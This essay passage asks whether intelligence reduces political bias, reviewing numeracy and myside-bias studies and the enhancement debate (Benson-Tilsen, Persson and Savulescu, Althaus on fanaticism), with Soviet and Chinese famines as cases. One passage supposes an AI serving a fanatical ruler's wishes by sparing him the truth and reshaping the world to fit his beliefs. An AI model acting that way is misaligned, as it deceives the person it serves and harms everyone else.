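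### Later replications

The 45-point gap was 20 points larger than the 25-point gap, but the margin of error on that difference was 16 points, so the real difference could have been as small as 4 points.

A larger experiment did not find this effect. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, using the same numbers across five political topics. People did show bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not.

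On gun control, the original topic, less numerate people appeared more biased. Those in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when they liked the answer, compared with 2 points for those in the upper half. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that numerate people are more biased.

Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results. The count depends on how the effect is defined. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, showed 746 western Europeans data on immigration and report reproducing the effect but finding no greater polarization among numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues list this as a failure. They also list as a failure *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, an experiment with 1,114 participants in which Democrats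 and Republicans answered equally well on every question. Since those participants showed no political bias, the result is little evidence about whether numeracy increases it. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, published a guest post in 2017 on whether another of the failed studies was a convincing replication.

The original authors had blamed some failures on small and unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues consulted one of them beforehand, who agreed that their sample was representative enough. Their study is the best single test so far, and it makes the claim that numeracy increases bias doubtful. But the bias was no smaller among numerate people. Although they were more accurate overall, they were still more accurate when the correct answer was one they wanted to hear than when it wasn't.

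Other experiments suggest that the bias depends partly on how much work the right answer takes. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a similar table and asked whether Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially, and few people then insisted on their own view.

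This gives a reason to expect that very high ability reduces such errors more than differences within the ordinary range suggest. Someone who can work out the percentages at a glance is in much the same position as someone who reads them on the page, and might be just as willing to accept them. But a person of average ability would get the same benefit if somebody else did the arithmetic, and a leader could have asked his statisticians for honest percentages.

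### Intelligence and myside bias

Reading tables is only a small part of political thinking. People also choose which arguments to look for and how hard to question the ones they meet. Myside bias is the tendency to do all of this in ways that favour what one already believes. In a typical test, psychologists ask people to write arguments on both sides of a question they have an opinion on, then count how many more each person produces for their own side.

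Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak summarize this research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and conclude that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. This surprised them because more intelligent people do better on many reasoning problems. One explanation is that intelligent people can think of more objections to their own views but are no more inclined to do so. People taking intelligence tests are always given the problem to solve, so the tests never measure whether they would have looked for it themselves.

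A recent German study supports the weak link. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked 1,359 people to judge 20 factual claims about climate and crime, such as whether Germany's greenhouse gas emissions were still rising every year. The correct answers suited the left for half the claims and the right for the other half. For each half, the researchers measured how well a person could tell true claims from false ones:

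*d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)*

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. Suppose a man accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones when the correct answers suit his party. His *d′* is 1.37. When they suit the other party, he accepts 60 and 45 per cent, and his *d′* is 0.38. The difference between the two scores indicates his bias.

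Education had almost no correlation with the strength of this bias (0.01), and people who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (0.15). Political values and party loyalty together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the bias scores, with values accounting for most of that. Because the scores run from left to right, values predict which side a person's errors will favour, but may not predict how biased he is. Schooling and political knowledge are imperfect measures of intelligence.

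Some research suggests that liberals and conservatives of higher cognitive ability disagree more about politics. Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and her colleagues followed 1,267 Americans through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Liberals and conservatives with higher scores for numeracy and vocabulary disagreed more about the disease than those with lower scores, according to PsyPost's *study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger*. *Pro-Science Beliefs* describes a similar pattern for climate change, stem cells and evolution, on which the most reflective liberals and conservatives are furthest apart. *From political to democratic sophistication*, a review from December 2025, concludes that people who know a lot about politics are especially prone to biased reasoning, although curiosity about science and a wish to be accurate can counteract it.

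These patterns could arise even if able people don't twist the evidence. Gordon Pennycook and other psychologists point out that two people may start with different beliefs because they trust different sources. If each reads his own newspaper, the one who understands and remembers more of it will end up further from the other side. An intelligent reader of *People's Daily* in 1958 would have known more reasons than his neighbours to expect a record harvest.

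### Open-minded thinking and forecasting

Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, should protect a person from such errors better than intelligence alone. Research on forecasting supports this. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues report on a tournament in which 743 people forecast 199 world events over two years. Open-minded people forecast more accurately, as did people with greater cognitive ability, people with more political knowledge, and people who revised their forecasts often.

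This is good evidence that ability helps with the kind of question the three governments got wrong, since the forecasters had to predict political and economic events rather than solve puzzles. But the forecasters gave precise probabilities, the organizers scored them once the outcomes were known, and everyone could see who had done badly. Mao's officials also predicted harvests, but he promoted those whose predictions were least accurate.

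*Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025), a conference poster, reports three studies in which people who scored high on open-minded thinking and intellectual humility showed more myside bias than others. They were also better at judging the arguments for their own side. The researchers suggest that these people had already thought about the question and had good reasons for their view. If so, tests of myside bias partly measure whether people have already made up their minds, and a strong preference for one side is not always a fault. The studies have not yet had the scrutiny of full publication.

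### Prejudice and cooperation

The case for intelligence rests on attitudes towards other people as well as beliefs about facts. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with lower cognitive ability express more prejudice against low-status groups, such as ethnic minorities. Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, review two explanations. Noticing a prejudice and holding it back takes mental effort, and more able people may find it easier to imagine how life looks to someone unlike themselves. R. M. Hare's argument against fanatics relied on this kind of imagination.

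Cassario and colleagues then asked whether the tolerance extends to political opponents. They used two national surveys in which 9,035 Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test and rated how warmly they felt towards groups such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists. People who did better on the test were colder towards groups on the other political side and warmer towards groups on their own. The pattern was stronger among liberals. The researchers suggest that people need to understand their country's political conflicts to know which groups oppose their side, and that more able people understand those conflicts better.

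Earlier studies in their review also link higher ability to more negative attitudes towards high-status groups. This matters for the communist cases because the governments often targeted people they described as privileged, such as kulaks, landlords and the bourgeoisie. American surveys do not show how Soviet officials felt about kulaks, but they give no reason to expect that intelligent people's tolerance of minorities would have protected those classed as oppressors under a theory.

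Intelligence also seems to help people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated games for money. Groups with higher scores cooperated much more in the long run. Conscientious and agreeable people also cooperated more, but that effect faded.

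A simple version of such a game shows why looking ahead helps. Two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he earns 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat him and then cheats from then on. If you always cooperate, you can expect 3 × 4 = 12. If you always cheat, you get 5 in the first round and can expect 1 × 3 = 3 from the later ones, for a total of 8. Cheating looks better only if you consider just the first round, where it earns 5 instead of 3.

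Proto and colleagues found that intelligence mattered most in games like this one, where a quick gain leads to a larger loss. Mao reasoned the same way in 1956 when he argued that a hen must eat to lay eggs. But this argument depends on the partner being able to respond. If he must keep cooperating whatever you do, cheating earns 5 × 4 = 20, and a far-sighted player who cares only about his own winnings will cheat every time. Peasants could respond a little by working less and killing their animals, but the prisoners at S-21 could not respond at all.

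These experiments support the claim that intelligent people make better partners for people who have some power over them. They don't test whether intelligent people also treat the powerless better. The research on prejudice comes closest to answering that.

### From the laboratory to the famines

Most of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes online answering questions for small payments. None of them governed anyone or risked arrest for a correct answer. They also had ordinary levels of ability. Stagnaro and colleagues found that bias was roughly constant across the range of ability they tested, but it might rise or fall among people with much more ability, whether they were born with it or gained it through some future technology.

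The missing stakes could distort the results in both directions. A volunteer loses nothing by getting the table wrong, so he may not bother to calculate, while a ruler whose factories depend on the harvest has a strong reason to. But an official who has read the figures correctly may still, out of fear, report the answer his superior wants, and an experiment that scores only private answers will not detect this.

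Some of the historical errors closely resemble the skin-cream problem. Suppose that harvests had risen in 223 of 298 counties that killed their sparrows and in 107 of 128 that left them alone. An official who celebrated the 223 successes would make the same mistake as most of the volunteers. People who credited China's collectives with the good harvests of the mid-1950s mistook a coincidence in time for a cause. Numerate people are better at avoiding that mistake, at least on uncontroversial subjects. A study of American college students, *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, found that numerate students were less easily misled by news articles about science, though the researchers warn that the benefit might disappear on subjects such as guns and climate change.

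Officials who searched for hidden enemies also made errors of probability when they treated a missed quota or a confession under torture as proof of guilt. But these judgments were as politically charged as questions about gun bans. The experiments suggest that a more numerate Politburo would have read such evidence more accurately, but would still have accepted a conclusion that blamed kulaks more readily than one that blamed its own quotas.

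Greater intelligence would have helped leaders much less when officials had invented the harvest reports. An intelligent leader might have ordered an independent count of the grain sooner, and the forecasting research suggests that an open-minded leader would have done so even sooner.

The tests also don't cover decisions that were not caused by a mistake. Every question about the skin cream has a correct answer, and a numerate person is more likely to find it. Stalin's decision to keep exporting grain during the famine was not an error of this kind, so a more numerate ruler could have made it too.

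## The dispute over trusting people with enhanced intelligence

Because an intelligent ruler can still be callous, philosophers who want to improve human beings disagree about what to change. Some favour cognitive enhancement, which would use biological or technical means to improve people's ability to reason and learn. Others think this would be dangerous without moral enhancement, which would use similar means to change motives such as sympathy and fairness. The dispute has revived among people who fear that advanced AI will destroy humanity, because some of them want to make people more intelligent in time to prevent it.

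### Harris, Persson and Savulescu

The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested that a drug might one day weaken a person's aversion to other races. The British philosopher John Harris replied in a 2011 article, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, that racism is unlikely to be a bare reflex, like a dislike of spiders. He argued that racists hold false beliefs about a group and generalize carelessly from a few of its members, and that education and clear thinking can correct both faults. If he is right, anything that helps people reason better is already a form of moral progress.

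Harris also objected to altering motives directly. He valued what he called, after Milton, the freedom to fall, and thought that if a drug made people unable to do wrong, they would deserve no credit for doing right. Feelings are also a poor guide to action, because they don't tell a person what would be best for everyone. If a drug had doubled Lev Kopelev's sympathy for everyone while he was searching Ukrainian houses for grain, he might have searched harder, because he believed workers needed the grain.

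Mao's decision to spare the sparrows supports Harris's view, since Mao ended a deadly policy after receiving new information, without any apparent change in his aims. Stalin's grain exports are evidence against it, because he continued them after he had written about famine.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could make a catastrophe more likely. In their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, they point out that it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could kill several people in a crowd on any day, but few drivers ever get the chance to save that many. Science increases the harm that one person or a small group can do. Human motives, which evolved in small groups, have not kept up, and people still care far more about their families and neighbours than about distant strangers.

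An invented example shows why they worry about speed. Suppose 1,000 people know how to make a weapon that could kill millions, and one person in 100,000 would be willing to use it. The chance that any of the 1,000 is willing is about 1 per cent. If cognitive enhancement lets a million people understand the weapon, about ten of them will be willing. Moral enhancement would then have to reduce the share of willing people a thousandfold to restore the original level of danger.

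This is also the main practical problem with their remedy. Even if a perfect moral treatment reached 99 per cent of the million, 10,000 people would remain untreated, and the danger would still be ten times what it was at the start. The people most willing to use the weapon would probably be the most likely to refuse treatment. Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that a safe treatment should perhaps be compulsory, as schooling is. But a government would have to enforce that, and in the Soviet Union Stalin would have decided who needed treatment.

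They have a better answer on freedom. A person who is kind by nature is no less free than a cruel one, so a treatment that made other people equally kind need not take away their freedom. They can also use Harris's example against him by asking why so many people accept false beliefs about other races on weak evidence. If hostility makes those beliefs attractive, people who lose one through education may look for another to justify their hostility. This reply has some support from experiments in which numerate people were about as biased as everyone else.

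Ezhov, Stalin's police chief, spoke of sacrificing ten innocent people to catch one spy. His remark supports Persson and Savulescu, because he knew the ten were innocent. Kopelev's memoir is evidence against their view, since he seems to have had ordinary sympathy but a false belief about who deserved it. Their warning about science also fits the three regimes only loosely. Stalin's power came from his office, and he did not need advanced technology to stop peasants from buying railway tickets.

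### Benson-Tilsen's case for more intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, defended the project in November 2025 in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival. He believes that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human mental work, would kill everyone unless researchers first learned how to give it safe aims. He hopes that much more intelligent people could solve this problem or persuade others to stop building such AI. He has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius, and expects that the easiest way to achieve them would be to change or select the genes of future children.

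One of his arguments is the reversal test, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Making people less intelligent would probably not make humanity safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest. More intelligence would therefore probably help. He admits that this is not a proof, and he later raised a good objection to it himself. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. The present level could therefore be safer than levels just above or below it without this being a coincidence.

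Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harming people is easier than helping them, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, while a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Because good results require more knowledge, he argues, greater intelligence should help people do good more than it helps them do harm. His argument is most persuasive when a shortage of ideas prevents a good result. It applies less well to the Soviet famine, because Stalin did not want the foreign help that others had proposed.

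He thinks foresight matters most when people cannot learn by trial and error. A country has only one government and cannot try out a hundred constitutions to see which works. Zhu Xi's warning about sparrows supports this view, because he gave it before China lost its birds. The deaths of Kondratiev and Chayanov are evidence against it, since the state shot both economists even though they understood Soviet farming well.

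Critics say that humanity needs better values more than cleverness. Benson-Tilsen answers that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental tasks, and that people need to understand the world before they can form good values. He also thinks intelligence makes self-deception harder. People readily ignore a danger that seems abstract or distant, but they rarely jump off a roof because they have convinced themselves they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger feel close. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will pull his arm away from a used needle, although he can't see the virus.

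This is a plausible account of Mao's campaign against sparrows, since people could only infer the danger from ecology until the insects arrived. It explains Stalin's conduct less well, because even Sholokhov's vivid letter did not make him change his general policy.

Benson-Tilsen also expects enhanced intelligence to help the majority restrain dangerous people, provided that everyone can have it. If only a small group had access, that group might escape everyone else's control. He therefore assumes general access, and he thinks enhancing only people of good character would be impractical and unfair. If access is general, supporters of enhancement cannot promise that only trustworthy people will receive it.

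### His own list of objections

In a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of why the project might make matters worse. He does not believe many of them as stated, but says some give him "real pause".

One is that people might become more capable without becoming wiser. He compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, he would do little damage, but strength alone would be disastrous. The imbalance could arise because scientists can most easily raise what they can measure, and they have better tests for IQ than for wisdom. Benson-Tilsen's definition of intelligence includes judgement and the ability to understand other people's feelings, but leaves out kindness and conscientiousness.

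Enhanced people might also become overconfident. Someone used to being cleverer than everyone around them may stop taking advice, or trust their own judgment too much about when to break a rule. The first people to choose enhancement, for themselves or their children, might already be unusually reckless, since they would be going ahead while others urged caution. Enhanced people could also form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and rarely challenge each other, while the rest of society trusts them too much.

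People with enhanced intelligence might be hard to correct, because ordinary people might not understand their actions well enough to tell when they were lying or mistaken. The three regimes silenced their critics by force, but those critics could follow the regimes' arguments. Any farmer could see that the claims of record harvests were impossible. A ruler whose plans were too complicated for anyone outside his circle to check might escape correction without arresting anyone.

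Benson-Tilsen adds that values may change more slowly than technology. Scientific progress often depends on difficult ideas, which intelligence helps people find. A change of values may depend more on persuasion, time to think, and people deciding what they care about. Intelligent people also respond to the rewards around them, which often favour short-term gains over the good of humanity. Chinese officials who exaggerated their harvests were responding to such rewards.

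He generally answers that if society uses intelligence for bad ends, someone has to repair society, which is also a hard problem that requires intelligence. This may be true, but it does not show that the repair would come before the damage. If enhancement speeds up weapons research by ten years and moral progress by two, people will have eight more years to misuse the weapons, even though intelligence has helped with both.

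### Whether strategic competence grows with intelligence

A reader raised a related doubt in the comments on part 2. Assuming his IQ was 145, he calculated that about 11 million people were more intelligent than he was, yet almost none of them were working to prevent an AI catastrophe. Ten years earlier they might not have thought about it, but now they had heard of AI. He concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, more intelligent people might create hard strategic problems faster than they solve them.

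His figure of 11 million was probably too high, because it applied the average IQ of rich countries to the whole world. Other assumptions gave him totals between 1 million and 7.5 million. More seriously, he counted only the intelligent people who do nothing. Suppose 1,000 people work seriously on the problem, 500 from the 10 million most intelligent and 500 from the other 8 billion. Almost nobody in either group works on it, but the most intelligent are 800 times as likely to. His argument also assumes that he has judged the danger correctly, since people who think it is small have no strategic reason to drop their other work.

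Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence, like solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people and organizing large groups, requires high intelligence combined with other traits that nobody has yet identified. People with those traits benefit greatly from more intelligence, while those without them can partly compensate with intelligence and good ideas but gain much less for their effort.

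A simple formula illustrates his reply:

*strategic competence = intelligence × other traits*

Suppose one person scores 1 for the other traits and another scores 5. If both raise their intelligence from 10 to 15, the first gains 5 points of competence and the second gains 25. Enhancement helps both but widens the gap between them. If the missing traits are rare, most enhanced people will become much better at technical work and only slightly better at judging what to do with it.

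Khieu Samphan and Hou Yuon had similar doctorates but seem to have judged the same policy differently, which fits this reply. The trait that made the difference may have been courage, but two men are too few to show which it was.

Another commenter thought the best argument against enhancement was that there is no test for wisdom, so developers would aim for a higher IQ simply because they could measure it. Benson-Tilsen said he wanted to find ways to measure wisdom, and suggested that good ideas combined with some extra intelligence could make people wiser.

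### Fanatics who reflect

David Althaus and his co-authors are less optimistic that understanding improves values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and will use any means, including extreme violence. The paper counts Stalin and Mao among the fanatics and quotes a Khmer Rouge slogan that the organization "cannot make mistakes".

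Some AI researchers have hoped that a powerful AI could act on what a person would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more like the person he wished to be. Althaus and his co-authors doubt that this would make a fanatic safe. He may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and he may deny that new knowledge should change his beliefs. They imagine a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has tortured and executed thousands. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that served his wishes might spare him this realization and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

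Althaus had already written in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that fanaticism and malevolence worried him more than limited intelligence or ordinary bias. Fanatical or malevolent people may resist changing, and some want others to suffer. He acknowledged that some malevolent people dislike their urges and would remove them if they could.

The argument shows why a fanatic might refuse to reflect, but it is weaker evidence that his values would survive reflection. Kopelev was once certain enough to take food from starving families, and he was later ashamed of it. The paper also says that many fanatics are capable of reform. A dictator's values may still survive, though, because he can refuse to reflect and nobody can make him.

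R. M. Hare thought real fanatics were too few to worry about, while Althaus and his co-authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people might reasonably count as fanatics. They base this very rough figure mainly on polls about support for ideological violence. Both claims can be true, because Hare meant people who would keep their ideal after fully imagining themselves as its victims, and no poll has tested how many people would.

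The authors' own survey is closer to a test of values. Of 1,084 people in six countries who passed the quality checks, 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the country, consistently favoured creating a hell to punish evil people forever. The authors warn that answers to such strange hypothetical questions are unreliable and that the online samples were not representative. The survey also measured people's views before any long reflection.

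Their theory allows better reasoning to do more good than their pessimism suggests. They say the most dangerous fanaticism requires high levels of all three traits, and that a "Bayesian Nazi", who adjusted his beliefs to the evidence, could still change his mind. Beliefs about evil enemies are also partly factual. If evidence removed a man's certainty or his false belief that his neighbours were plotting against him, he would be less dangerous even if he were still willing to kill. Li Jingquan's praise for the Party's "backbone" after millions had died in his province supports their view that fanatics keep their values. Mao's reversal on the sparrows is evidence against it, because a man they call a fanatic gave up a favourite policy after reading a scientific report.

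### Which deaths reveal a leader's aims

Althaus and his co-authors conclude that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They count intentional killings and leave out accidental famines because they think intention best reveals what people want for its own sake. Courts treat murder as worse than manslaughter partly for this reason. Althaus and his co-authors also expect advanced technology to prevent most accidental deaths, so the future will increasingly depend on the values of whoever controls it.

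To apply this rule, they had to classify the famines. In a footnote, they include the Ukrainian famine because they think Stalin deliberately worsened it to eliminate independence movements. They exclude about 30 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward as "unintended consequences of delusional agricultural theories".

The evidence does not separate the two famines so clearly. Biased policy probably caused a large part of the deaths in Ukraine, but even Ellman thinks Stalin may have intended to starve only a very small share of the victims. In China, killing sparrows is the only mistaken farming method whose death toll anyone has estimated, and it accounts for a small share of the total. Of the 30 million deaths that the authors exclude, about 23 million probably came after 1959, and by then Mao knew of widespread hunger.

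A consistent standard would treat the Ukrainian and Chinese famines more alike. If a death is intentional only when the leader wanted it, most of the Ukrainian deaths probably don't qualify. If a death is also intentional when the leader could foresee it and continued anyway, many of the Chinese deaths probably qualify too. The paper seems to apply the looser standard to Stalin and the stricter one to Mao.

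Leaving out the Great Leap as an accident also presupposes that its victims died mainly because of error. The remaining deaths will then tend to point towards values, so their count cannot show that values caused more of the total than mistakes did. The finding about fanaticism is still informative, since people also kill intentionally for other reasons. The essay attributes the deaths in Leopold II's Congo mainly to greed and those in the First World War mainly to competition between states. Elsewhere, it also blames Mao's ideology for the Great Leap, as an example of how dogmatism leads to bad decisions.

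Whether leaders intended deaths does not reliably show their final aims. Soviet police shot people on purpose in 1937, but Stalin may have approved the shootings because he wrongly believed the victims would help an invader. Unintended deaths can also reveal values, as the deaths that resulted from Stalin's grain exports did. Better technology would not necessarily prevent such deaths. Ships could have brought grain to China in 1959, but the government did not begin large imports until 1961.

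### Conquerors and the balance of power

A commenter on the essay about fanaticism objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols, he wrote, only wanted an empire, so a magic wand that abolished fanaticism would stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. One author replied that the wand would still be worth having if it might have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst recent atrocities. He added that a conqueror has no reason to want his enemies to suffer forever, and might reconsider his aims or accept a bargain.

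The commenter compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample people anyway. He made an exception for Stalin's terror, which he thought so useless and self-destructive that ideology had to be the cause. For most atrocities he blamed unequal power, and he wanted to give potential victims the means to fight back. The author answered that wars become more likely when rivals are equally strong, and pointed to the relative peace between 1990 and 2015, when the United States was dominant. In his view, the values of whoever holds power matter most.

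Lenin's decision to stop seizing grain in 1921, when peasants and sailors were in revolt, supports the commenter. But Stalin's successors kept one-party rule without repeating the famine or the terror, which supports the author.

The commenter's last argument applies even to enhanced idealists who begin with good values. He wrote that nobody can guarantee a powerful person will stay benevolent, so other people need enough power to stop that person if he changes. Mao criticized Stalin's grain policy but later demanded far more grain himself. The cause may have been a false belief about the harvest rather than a change of values, but in either case the peasants needed a way to refuse him.
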